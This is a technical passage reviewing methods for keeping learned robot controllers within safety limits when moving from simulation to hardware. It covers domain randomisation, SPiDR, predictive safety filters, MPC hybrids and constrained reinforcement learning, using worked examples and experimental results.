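*Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* (2025) applies a similar approach to an insect-sized flying robot. Training typically used 10 fine-tuning demonstrations, but the policies saved after three to six worked best on the hardware, so more imitation in simulation didn't always improve real flight.

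### Training on many models

Domain randomisation varies masses, friction and other simulator parameters during training, so the policy has to work on many versions of the robot. The method needs no feedback gain or tube, and simulators can run many versions in parallel.

A common formulation limits the average cost over all versions, which can hide violations. In the two-state example, suppose the actuator's strength is equally likely to be anywhere within 10 per cent of the modelled value. A command of 1.0 then delivers 1.0 on average, which is within the limit, but the delivered value exceeds it in half of the versions. Requiring the limit to hold in every version lowers the command to 0.909, the same value that constraint tightening gives.

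Allowing for a wider range of actuator error raises the task cost. For errors of up to 50 per cent in either direction, the largest safe command is 0.667, and the task cost with an accurate actuator rises to 1.11. Zhou and colleagues describe this general effect as trading optimality for robustness. A policy that also receives recent states and controls could avoid some of this increase by inferring the actuator's strength.

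Tests on random versions of the model, like tests from random starting states, can't certify safety outside the range they sample. If the real actuator is 20 per cent stronger than modelled, the command of 0.909 delivers 1.09, and no number of tests within 10 per cent of the modelled strength would show it.

As and colleagues prove that randomisation can fail to ensure safety even when the simulators' errors are tiny. In their example, either of two actions may lead to a state that earns a reward but incurs a safety cost. Suppose the first action leads there 51 per cent of the time in every simulator and the second 50 per cent, but on the real system the figures are 52 and 51 per cent. If the safety budget allows 51 per cent, training chooses the first action, because it earns more reward and stays within the budget in simulation. On the real system, only the second action does. Every simulator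 is within one percentage point of reality, and the same construction works for any smaller error. The violation shrinks with the error, so the example rules out a guarantee but does not show that violations must be large.

A wider range does not always help either. In a simulated race-car task, As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the domain-randomised policy still broke its safety constraint.

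### Safety on physical robots

SPiDR, the method that As and colleagues propose, adds a penalty for uncertainty to domain randomisation. At each training step it gives the same state and control to several versions of the simulator and measures how much their predicted next states differ. The safety cost becomes

c + λv,

where v is the variance of the predictions, summed over all state variables, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If three versions predict positions of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, for example, the variance is about 0.007, and with λ = 45 the penalty is 0.3. The policy learns to avoid states where the versions disagree because such states use up its safety budget. In a simulated pole-balancing task, the disagreement was largest when the pole was nearly upright and small differences could decide which way it fell.

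As and colleagues prove that the real expected cost stays within the budget if the penalty is large enough to cover the real model error. But v measures how much the simulators differ from one another, not from the robot. If they all omit the same tyre forces, v can be small even when their predictions are wrong. The proof that v can serve as the penalty therefore assumes that the real dynamics are close to the average of the simulators, and its bound still contains a term for the remaining mismatch. The guarantee covers only expected total cost, so individual runs may exceed the budget.

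Each policy ran five times on the race car and ten times on the Go1. On the Go1, each time step with any joint in the outermost quarter of its range counted as a cost. The domain-randomised policies met their budgets in simulation but greatly exceeded them on both robots, while SPiDR stayed within budget on both. SPiDR also performed the task better on the car, because the domain-randomised policy often overshot the target. On the Go1, the two performed about equally well, so how well a policy walked did not show whether it stayed within budget.

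As and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy on the car, lowering the cost budget during training. Even a budget of zero didn't make the real car safe, and with that budget the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the constraint. A smaller budget only reduces how much violation of the original limit the policy may accumulate, whereas tightening in MPC moves the limit itself.

For SPiDR, As and colleagues recommend starting with a large λ and then lowering it on the robot until the measured cost approaches the budget. The first real trial is safe only if the initial guess for λ is large enough.

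These experiments measured accumulated cost, not the share of runs with a violation. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) reports collision counts for a physical quadrotor. Its method, MPC-SafeGIL, disturbs the expert during simulated demonstrations so that the network can learn to recover from dangerous states. The resulting policy collided in 3 of 12 real flights, against 9 of 12 for plain imitation. If the two policies were equally safe, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

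In one comparison, the plainly trained policy avoided a crash in simulation, but the real drone collided when it started from the same situation. Passing in simulation was therefore weak evidence of safety even for that situation.

In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) trained a walking policy under limits on joint speed, acceleration and torque, then transferred it to a Unitree G1 humanoid. During training, each episode could end at random, with a probability that rose once a joint passed 70 per cent of a limit. The limits were much stricter for the upper body than for the legs, with joint speed, for example, capped at 1.5 radians per second rather than 10. With domain randomisation and no further training on the robot, the policy walked on grass, gravel and slopes. Its upper-body acceleration was less than half that of policies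 trained with rewards for smooth motion instead of constraints. Constraints can therefore improve behaviour on hardware, but lower average acceleration doesn't imply that the robot never exceeded its limits.

### Correcting the model from data

A robot can measure model error as it moves instead of preparing for every possible error. Zhou and colleagues add an unknown force and torque to the dynamics model of a simulated four-legged Unitree Go2. After each step, the algorithm compares the predicted and measured motion and slightly corrects its estimate of the force and torque. The model predictive controller (MPC) then plans with the corrected model, 200 times a second.

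On flat ground, with an unexpected downward force equal to the weight of 8 kilograms, correcting the MPC reduced its average position error from 11.9 centimetres to 4.3. A simpler method that estimated one constant force and torque over the planning horizon reached 4.6 centimetres, so most of the gain came from having any correction. In a second simulator, the uncorrected MPC failed with an 8-kilogram payload, while the corrected one kept the robot walking. Zhou and colleagues say their method may still fail under heavy loads on rough or changing ground, where sudden contacts make the error difficult to learn.

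Their guarantee concerns regret, the extra cost compared with a controller that knows the disturbance from the start. Over T steps, the regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), so the average extra cost per step tends to zero. The bound on this average shrinks slowly, taking 16 times as many steps to halve. The result requires, among other things, that the chosen functions can represent the unknown force and that the estimated systems are stable.

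This guarantee doesn't ensure safety, because one collision adds a finite amount to the total cost, and its share of the average shrinks as the run gets longer. The planning problem also constrains only the controls, so the guarantee wouldn't keep the robot's body away from an obstacle even if the learned model were exact.

The guarantee doesn't carry over to a policy trained beforehand, because it depends on solving the planning problem again with each new model. In the two-state example, once the MPC's model includes the extra 10 per cent of actuator strength, its command drops from 1.0 to 0.909, while the fixed policy still outputs 1.0. Dividing the policy's output by 1.1 would fix this simple case, but there is no such easy correction for a heavy payload or a slippery floor.

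The policy could instead receive the estimated error as an extra input. Training would then have to make the policy agree with the optimiser over a range of estimates as well as states, and the safety margin would have to cover the time before the estimate becomes accurate. The short training time that Tagliabue and How report might allow retraining between flights, but a drone that meets an unexpected gust can't wait 100 seconds for a new policy.

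Data can also correct the plan instead of the model. Srikanthan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Synthesizing Dynamics-Aware Trajectories for Underactuated Robotic Systems*, trained a network to predict how well an existing controller would follow a proposed path r. Their planner then solves

minimise C(r) + g(x₀, r) subject to the limits on r,

where C is the task cost and g is the predicted cost of tracking the path from the starting state x₀. They report better tracking on a physical quadrotor without any additional training. They derive this from an augmented Lagrangian but keep only its squared penalty, so some difference between the path and the robot's motion usually remains. The limits apply to the path, which means that the robot itself may still violate them.

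### Can varied training beat a nominal optimiser?

Training a policy to agree with an optimiser may not be the best way to prepare it for a real robot. A policy trained on many versions of the model might tolerate errors that would cause an optimiser to fail if it used only a nominal model, which is a best guess with no allowance for error.

Zhou and colleagues' nominal MPC failed under a payload that its model didn't include. In the drone experiment, domain randomisation raised plain imitation's success rate in wind from under 1 per cent to 95 per cent. RAMU, a robust reinforcement learning method that As and colleagues trained on only one version of the simulator, completed 12 per cent of its Go1 trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all of its trials. They suspect that RAMU failed mainly because it lacked domain randomisation, although they ran RAMU with its default settings.

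The drone experiment suggests another explanation, that training on more states may have mattered more than training on more models. DAgger reached 98 per cent success in the same wind without any disturbances in training, because the network's own mistakes took it to states away from the path.

Nominal optimisers can also work well on real robots. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary DDP-type optimiser with one MuJoCo model on quadrupeds and a full-sized humanoid. It made a quadruped walk on its hind legs despite what they call "obvious model mismatch". The optimiser replanned 50 times a second, and feedback adjusted the controls 300 times a second. Replanning and feedback can both correct errors that would grow under a fixed plan. When the humanoid trotted on the spot, feedback improved tracking by about 30 per cent over eight seconds. Without feedback, the robot briefly failed and needed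 support from an overhead frame. The system also relied on motion capture and let users tune the planner while the robot moved, so these results may not carry over to less controlled conditions.

The Go1 results are evidence against relying on domain randomisation alone for safety, since the policy walked well but exceeded its safety budget. None of these studies counts violations for both a domain-randomised policy and a nominal optimiser on the same physical robot. A fair comparison would also include an optimiser with tightened limits. Otherwise, only the learned policy would account for model error, and it would be hard to tell whether learning or planning copes better with a wrong model.

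## What are the alternatives to agreement reached in training?

One alternative is to keep an optimiser running on the robot to check or produce the commands. It can apply the limits at the robot's actual state, but it needs a fast enough computer and a good enough model. Another is constrained reinforcement learning, which has no optimiser and uses multipliers to limit violations while the policy learns by trial and error. It produces an ordinary network that takes little computation to run, but it usually limits only the average violation.

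| Approach | What it constrains | When | Computing on the robot | Dependence on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in training | The optimiser's plans, and the policy as far as it matches them | During training, at the training states | One network evaluation per command | The plans are only as safe as the model |
| Safety filter | A predicted trajectory from the current state | Before each command | Up to one trajectory optimisation per command | The guarantee needs an accurate model or a bound on its error |
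| Network combined with running MPC | The optimiser's plan, but not always the final command | At each replanning | Optimisation plus network | Replanning and learning correct some errors, without a guarantee |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | Usually the expected total safety cost of a run | During training, over sampled runs | One network evaluation per command | It needs only a simulator, but inherits the simulator's errors |

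### A filter between the policy and the robot

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a filter that works with any policy, however it was trained. At each step, the filter solves

minimise ‖u₀ − π(x; θ)‖² over the controls u₀, …, u_N₋₁, subject to

x₀ = x, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), g(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0 at every step k, and x_N in S.

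Here x is the robot's current state and S is the terminal set, a region where a known simple controller can keep the robot within its limits forever. For a car, S might contain the states where it is stopped on a clear road. The filter doesn't use the task cost. It looks for the control closest to the policy's that still leaves the robot a safe path to S. If the policy's own control does, the filter passes it on unchanged.

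Suppose a cart rolls towards a wall at the 10-metre mark. Each second its speed changes by at most 1 metre per second, and it then moves at the new speed. The policy always outputs full acceleration. When the cart is at the 4-metre mark and moving at 2 metres per second, the filter accepts this command because it is still safe. The speed rises to 3, and full braking then brings it down to 2, 1 and 0, so the cart stops at exactly 10 metres.

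One second later the cart is at 7 metres with a speed of 3. Full acceleration would now take it through the wall. Coasting would take it to 10 metres, which is a legal position, but at a speed of 3 it couldn't stop there. A check of the next state alone would allow coasting, but the filter rejects it because no continuation ends in S, so only full braking is left.

Full braking was also the next control in the plan from the previous second. Whenever the filter finds a solution, it stores the remaining controls as a backup plan. If the solver fails or runs out of time at the next step, the robot applies the stored controls in order, then switches to the simple controller for S. With an exact model, a safe continuation always exists once the filter has found its first solution, because the stored plan followed by the simple controller is itself a solution. The filter can therefore miss a deadline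 without losing its guarantee. Any permitted solution is enough for safety, even if it isn't the best one.

The guarantee fails if the model is wrong. If the cart's brakes are 10 per cent weaker than modelled, braking from 7 metres takes it to 9.1 metres at 2.1 metres per second. No plan can stop it in time from there, and the backup plan sends it into the wall at 1.2 metres per second. Planning with the weaker brakes and a horizon of at least five steps would have prevented this by reducing the first acceleration from 1 to 0.85. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter allows for model uncertainty, as the margins in tube MPC do.

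The terminal set can be just as hard to obtain. An arm can stop and a drone can hover, but a humanoid can't freeze in mid-stride. If S is too small or the horizon too short, the filter rejects safe commands. A safe robot may also be useless, like the cart, which ends up stopped against the wall while its policy still commands full acceleration.

### Filtering without a dynamics model

A simpler optimisation can limit how quickly commands change. Robot policies that learn from camera images and human demonstrations often produce jerky motion. *DiffOG* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) passes the policy's planned actions through a quadratic program, which returns a smoother sequence that keeps the difference between successive actions within fixed bounds. A transformer, a type of neural network, sets the program's weights for each sequence and is trained to keep the output close to the demonstrations.

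The program has a solution whenever the lower bound is below the upper one, so it needs no backup plan. But it has no dynamics model, obstacles or terminal set. If the actions are joint angles, the bounds limit the commanded joint speeds but don't prevent low-speed collisions.

On a physical two-armed robot, each call to the program covered a whole sequence of actions. A call took 0.064 seconds when the robot was arranging cups and a bowl, on top of 0.153 seconds for the policy itself. When the robot was moving a glass with a spoon balanced on top, the times were 0.047 and 0.070 seconds. The original policy and DiffOG each succeeded in 9 of 15 attempts at the cup-and-bowl task. In the glass task, the original policy succeeded in 3 of 15 attempts and DiffOG in 10. If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2.5 per cent of the time.

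A comparison with simple clipping shows why training should take a filter's limits into account. Clipping enforced the same bounds by cutting oversized changes back to the limit, but it succeeded in only 2 of 15 attempts at arranging the cups and bowl. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, it lowered the success rate from 83 to 59 per cent, while DiffOG achieved 81 to 82 per cent. Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to training the policy without the limits, so that clipping moves its actions away from the demonstrated ones. A safety filter that often overrides its policy could cause the same problem.

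### Learning around a running optimiser

Other hybrids run a full model predictive controller and train a network to improve its behaviour. The network can act on the optimiser's output or on its input, and the choice affects which limits still apply to the final command.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Residual MPC*, add the network's torque to the optimiser's. Both run 100 times a second on the MIT Humanoid, a 25-kilogram robot with 18 motorised joints, and the leg motors receive

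τ = τ_MPC + 0.1 · τ_network.

The network is trained by reinforcement learning with the optimiser in the loop. In simulation, it extended the range of forward speeds the robot could follow by about 78 per cent compared with MPC alone. It also stopped the knees from colliding in fast turns. The optimiser had no constraint against such collisions. They are hard to express as smooth inequalities, but a simulator can easily detect and penalise them.

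However, nothing checks the combined torque against the optimiser's limits, so the robot's foot may slip even if the plan respects the friction limit. The network's torque generally worked against the optimiser's, and shortly before a foot was due to land the two were almost exactly opposed. On the physical robot, Jeon and colleagues tested walking forwards, walking sideways and turning. To protect the hardware, they avoided riskier tests, such as fast turns that might cause self-collisions, so the evidence for collision avoidance comes from simulation.

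Patrizi, Rizzardo and colleagues (2026), in *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion*, place the network before the optimiser. Choosing when each foot should leave the ground is a combinatorial problem that often takes too long to solve while the robot moves. Their network chooses these times and the body's target velocity, and the optimiser works out the motion. On Centauro, a 120-kilogram robot with four wheeled legs, the network runs 4 times a second and takes 0.334 milliseconds per evaluation. The optimiser runs 20 times a second and plans 1.5 seconds ahead.

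The network also receives a measure of how poorly the last optimisation went, which combines the plan's objective value with its constraint errors. A training episode ends if this measure becomes too large, so the network learns to avoid requests that the optimiser can't handle. If a requested step must begin almost immediately, the optimiser may find no feasible motion, but a longer wait makes the robot slower to react.

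The combined controller transferred from simulation to the real Centauro without domain randomisation. But the optimiser had no limits on joint torque, and it approximated its other inequality limits with quadratic barrier costs, which discourage violations without ruling them out. On the real robot, the network received measurements, but each optimisation started from the state that the previous one had predicted. If a push moves the robot away from that prediction, a plan within the limits may not keep the robot within them. Patrizi and colleagues leave tests with strong, lasting disturbances to future work.

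### Are optimisers still too slow?

The MIT Humanoid's optimiser can run 200 to 300 times a second on a single processor thread. That is at least nine times as fast as the KUKA arm's MPC, although the arm has fewer joints. The humanoid's optimiser is this fast because it solves a simplified problem. Its model covers the motion of the robot's body but not the individual joint torques, and it linearises the problem only once per control step. It then runs 25 iterations of ADMM, used here to solve a single planning problem. A network trained offline could copy a more detailed optimiser, because the time per solve matters less in training.

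Graphics processors (GPUs) allow larger problems. *TurboMPC* (Bravo-Palacios, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a solver that runs entirely on a GPU and also uses ADMM internally. The benchmarks used linear systems with control limits and simulated many runs in parallel, as a learning algorithm would. TurboMPC was up to 15 times faster than acados, a leading solver for ordinary processors, and up to 58 times faster than mpc.pytorch, an earlier GPU solver. For one problem at a time, the usual case on a robot, acados was the fastest overall, though TurboMPC caught up on larger problems and longer horizons.

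TurboMPC also controlled a full-sized car on a race track. With a horizon of 1,024 points, it kept the car on the track, while a comparison controller that solved part of the problem on an ordinary processor lost control. TurboMPC still controlled the car with more than 8,000 points. The racing problem softens its limits with slack variables, which allow violations but add a squared penalty for them. This ensures that the solver has an answer when the model is wrong, but the answer may break a limit. In the two-state example, a slack weight of 100 would change the optimal control at x = 2 from 1 to about 1.01.

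Speed is no longer a strong reason to replace the optimiser on robots that can carry such a processor, or whose problem can be simplified enough. It is still a reason for small robots, very high control rates and detailed models. Faster solvers could also help agreement in training, because a GPU can solve PLAL's planning problems for many tasks at once.

### Learning to predict the multipliers

Multipliers can also coordinate a planner and a learned controller on new tasks. *Coordinating Planning and Tracking in Layered Control Policies via Actor-Critic Learning* (Yang and Matni, 2024) splits the control policy into two layers. A planner chooses a path r within the state limits, and a learned tracker produces the controls to follow it. The agreement constraint is r = x, where x is the path the robot takes. A third component, the dual network, predicts the scaled multiplier ν from the starting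 state.

The planner solves

minimise C(r) + p(r + ν) subject to the limits on r,

where C is the task cost and p is a learned estimate of the effort and tracking error that the tracker will incur. The tracker then receives r + ν instead of r.

Suppose a robot should move 2 metres. If r is the planned distance and x is the distance moved, the task cost is ½(r − 2)² and the effort cost is ½x². The tracker minimises its effort cost plus half the squared distance to its target, so it covers half the distance requested. Without a multiplier, the planner chooses r = 1.33 and the robot moves 0.67 metres. If the robot has to move at least 0.9 metres to clear a doorway, it falls short even though the plan satisfies the limit. With a multiplier of ν = 1, the planner chooses r = 1 and sends the tracker a target of 2, so the robot moves 1 metre, as planned. The multiplier makes up for the tracker's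 predictable shortfall, whereas the squared penalty in Srikanthan and colleagues' planner can only reduce it.

Training moves ν in the direction of r − x, much as ADMM would, but stores the result in the network's weights, so the tasks can change in every round. In PLAL, by contrast, a new sample starts with a multiplier of zero, which returned the policy to plain imitation in the two-state example. If a network had predicted the correct multiplier of −0.25 for the new sample at x = 2, the policy would have stayed at θ = 0.5. However, errors in the predicted multipliers become errors in the agreement. A prediction of −0.2 would have moved θ to 0.52, and the output at x = 2 would have exceeded the limit by 4 per cent.

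Yang and Matni prove that the dual network comes close to the optimal one for linear dynamics with quadratic costs and no limits, provided that the tracker is accurate enough. They tested the method in simulation on linear problems with limits and on a unicycle model. The planner must still solve an optimisation problem for each new starting state, while the tracker runs at every step. The method needs only a simulator, not the equations of motion. However, the state limits apply to the plan, so the robot stays within them only if it follows the plan closely enough.

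### Multipliers without an optimiser

Constrained reinforcement learning solves

maximise E[Σₜ r(xₜ, uₜ)] over the weights θ, subject to E[Σₜ c(xₜ, uₜ)] ≤ d,

where r is now a reward, c is a safety cost and d is the safety budget. The averages run over the policy's own rollouts. A common method trains the policy to maximise the reward minus λ times the safety cost, and then updates

λ ← max(0, λ + α(measured safety cost − d)),

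where α is a step size. There are no plans to agree with. The cost c can be anything that a simulator detects, including self-collision, and the algorithm doesn't need the derivatives of the dynamics.

Suppose a shortcut saves a robot one second but takes it inside a safety margin for one time step. The budget allows an average of 0.5 such steps per run. The best policy takes the shortcut with probability 0.5, so it enters the margin in half of its runs and still meets the constraint exactly. A budget of zero would forbid this, but training may then fail to find any policy that meets that budget, as happened with the race car.

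The example also shows why training may not converge. The policy maximises p − λ(p − 0.5), which is linear in p, so the best choice is always to take the shortcut when λ is below 1 and never to take it when λ is above 1. With α = 0.4 and λ = 0.9, the policy always takes the shortcut and λ rises to 1.1. The next policy never takes it, λ falls back to 0.9, and the cycle repeats. Averaged over all rounds, the safety cost is exactly the budget of 0.5. But an engineer installs a single policy, usually the last, and half of these policies use twice the budget.

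For this reason, a proof that the last policy converges (last-iterate convergence) is more useful than a proof that the average converges. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe how such oscillations cause violations during training. They reduce the oscillations by making the multiplier depend on the current violation and its rate of change as well as the accumulated violation.

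The squared penalty of the augmented Lagrangian also stops the oscillation in this example. With μ = 1, the best choice becomes p = 0.5 + (1 − λ)/μ. Starting from λ = 0.9, the best choice is p = 0.6, the multiplier rises to 1, and p then stays at 0.5. This calculation assumes that each round finds the best policy and measures its safety cost exactly, but training a neural network on a limited number of runs does neither. Convergence also wouldn't change what the constraint means, since the final policy still enters the margin in half of its runs. It also wouldn't keep a real robot within a budget met only in simulation, as the race-car and Go1 tests showed.

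A single multiplier can also hide differences between states. Suppose a robot starts equally often on the left or the right of a room, and spends one step inside the margin when it starts on the left and none when it starts on the right. Its average is 0.5, so λ doesn't change. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) replaces the single number with a network that outputs a multiplier for each state. The multiplier for the left side then rises until the policy changes its behaviour there. If no policy can be safe from some state, the multiplier there keeps growing, as in the infeasible problems described earlier, and a very large value can serve as a warning. The constraint at each state still limits an expected cost, and the network may predict too small a multiplier for states that rarely occur in training.

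### Choosing and combining

A safety filter is the best choice when a single violation would be serious, the model's error has a known bound and the robot has a safe state it can always reach. Running MPC online makes more sense when the optimiser is fast enough and the task changes often, because engineers can change its costs and limits without retraining a policy. Constrained reinforcement learning suits contacts and collisions that are easy to simulate but hard to write as smooth equations, if occasional violations are acceptable. Agreement reached in training is most useful when a good planner exists but the robot can't run it, or when the policy has to work from camera images.

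Agreement in training can also reduce the computation a safety filter needs. The robot can first simulate the policy from its current state. If the rollout respects every limit and ends in the terminal set, the policy's command solves the filter's problem, because its distance from the policy's output is zero. The optimiser has to run only when this check fails. With a network as fast as that of Milios and colleagues, a 20-step rollout takes less than 0.1 milliseconds plus the time to simulate the robot. A policy trained to match plans that end in the terminal set should usually pass the check near its training states.

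A robot too small to run any optimiser could use the same check. When a rollout fails, the robot would follow the rest of the last rollout that passed, then switch to the terminal set's controller. It would stop more often than with a full filter because it never searches for a safe alternative closer to the policy's proposal.

The policy can also supply the starting guess for an optimiser that runs on the robot. Le Lidec and colleagues found that this avoided the slowest solves on the UR5 arm, and Bravo-Palacios and colleagues consider robust starting guesses an open need for GPU solvers. A poor guess may slow the solve or lead to a worse plan, but the optimiser's problem still includes the limits.
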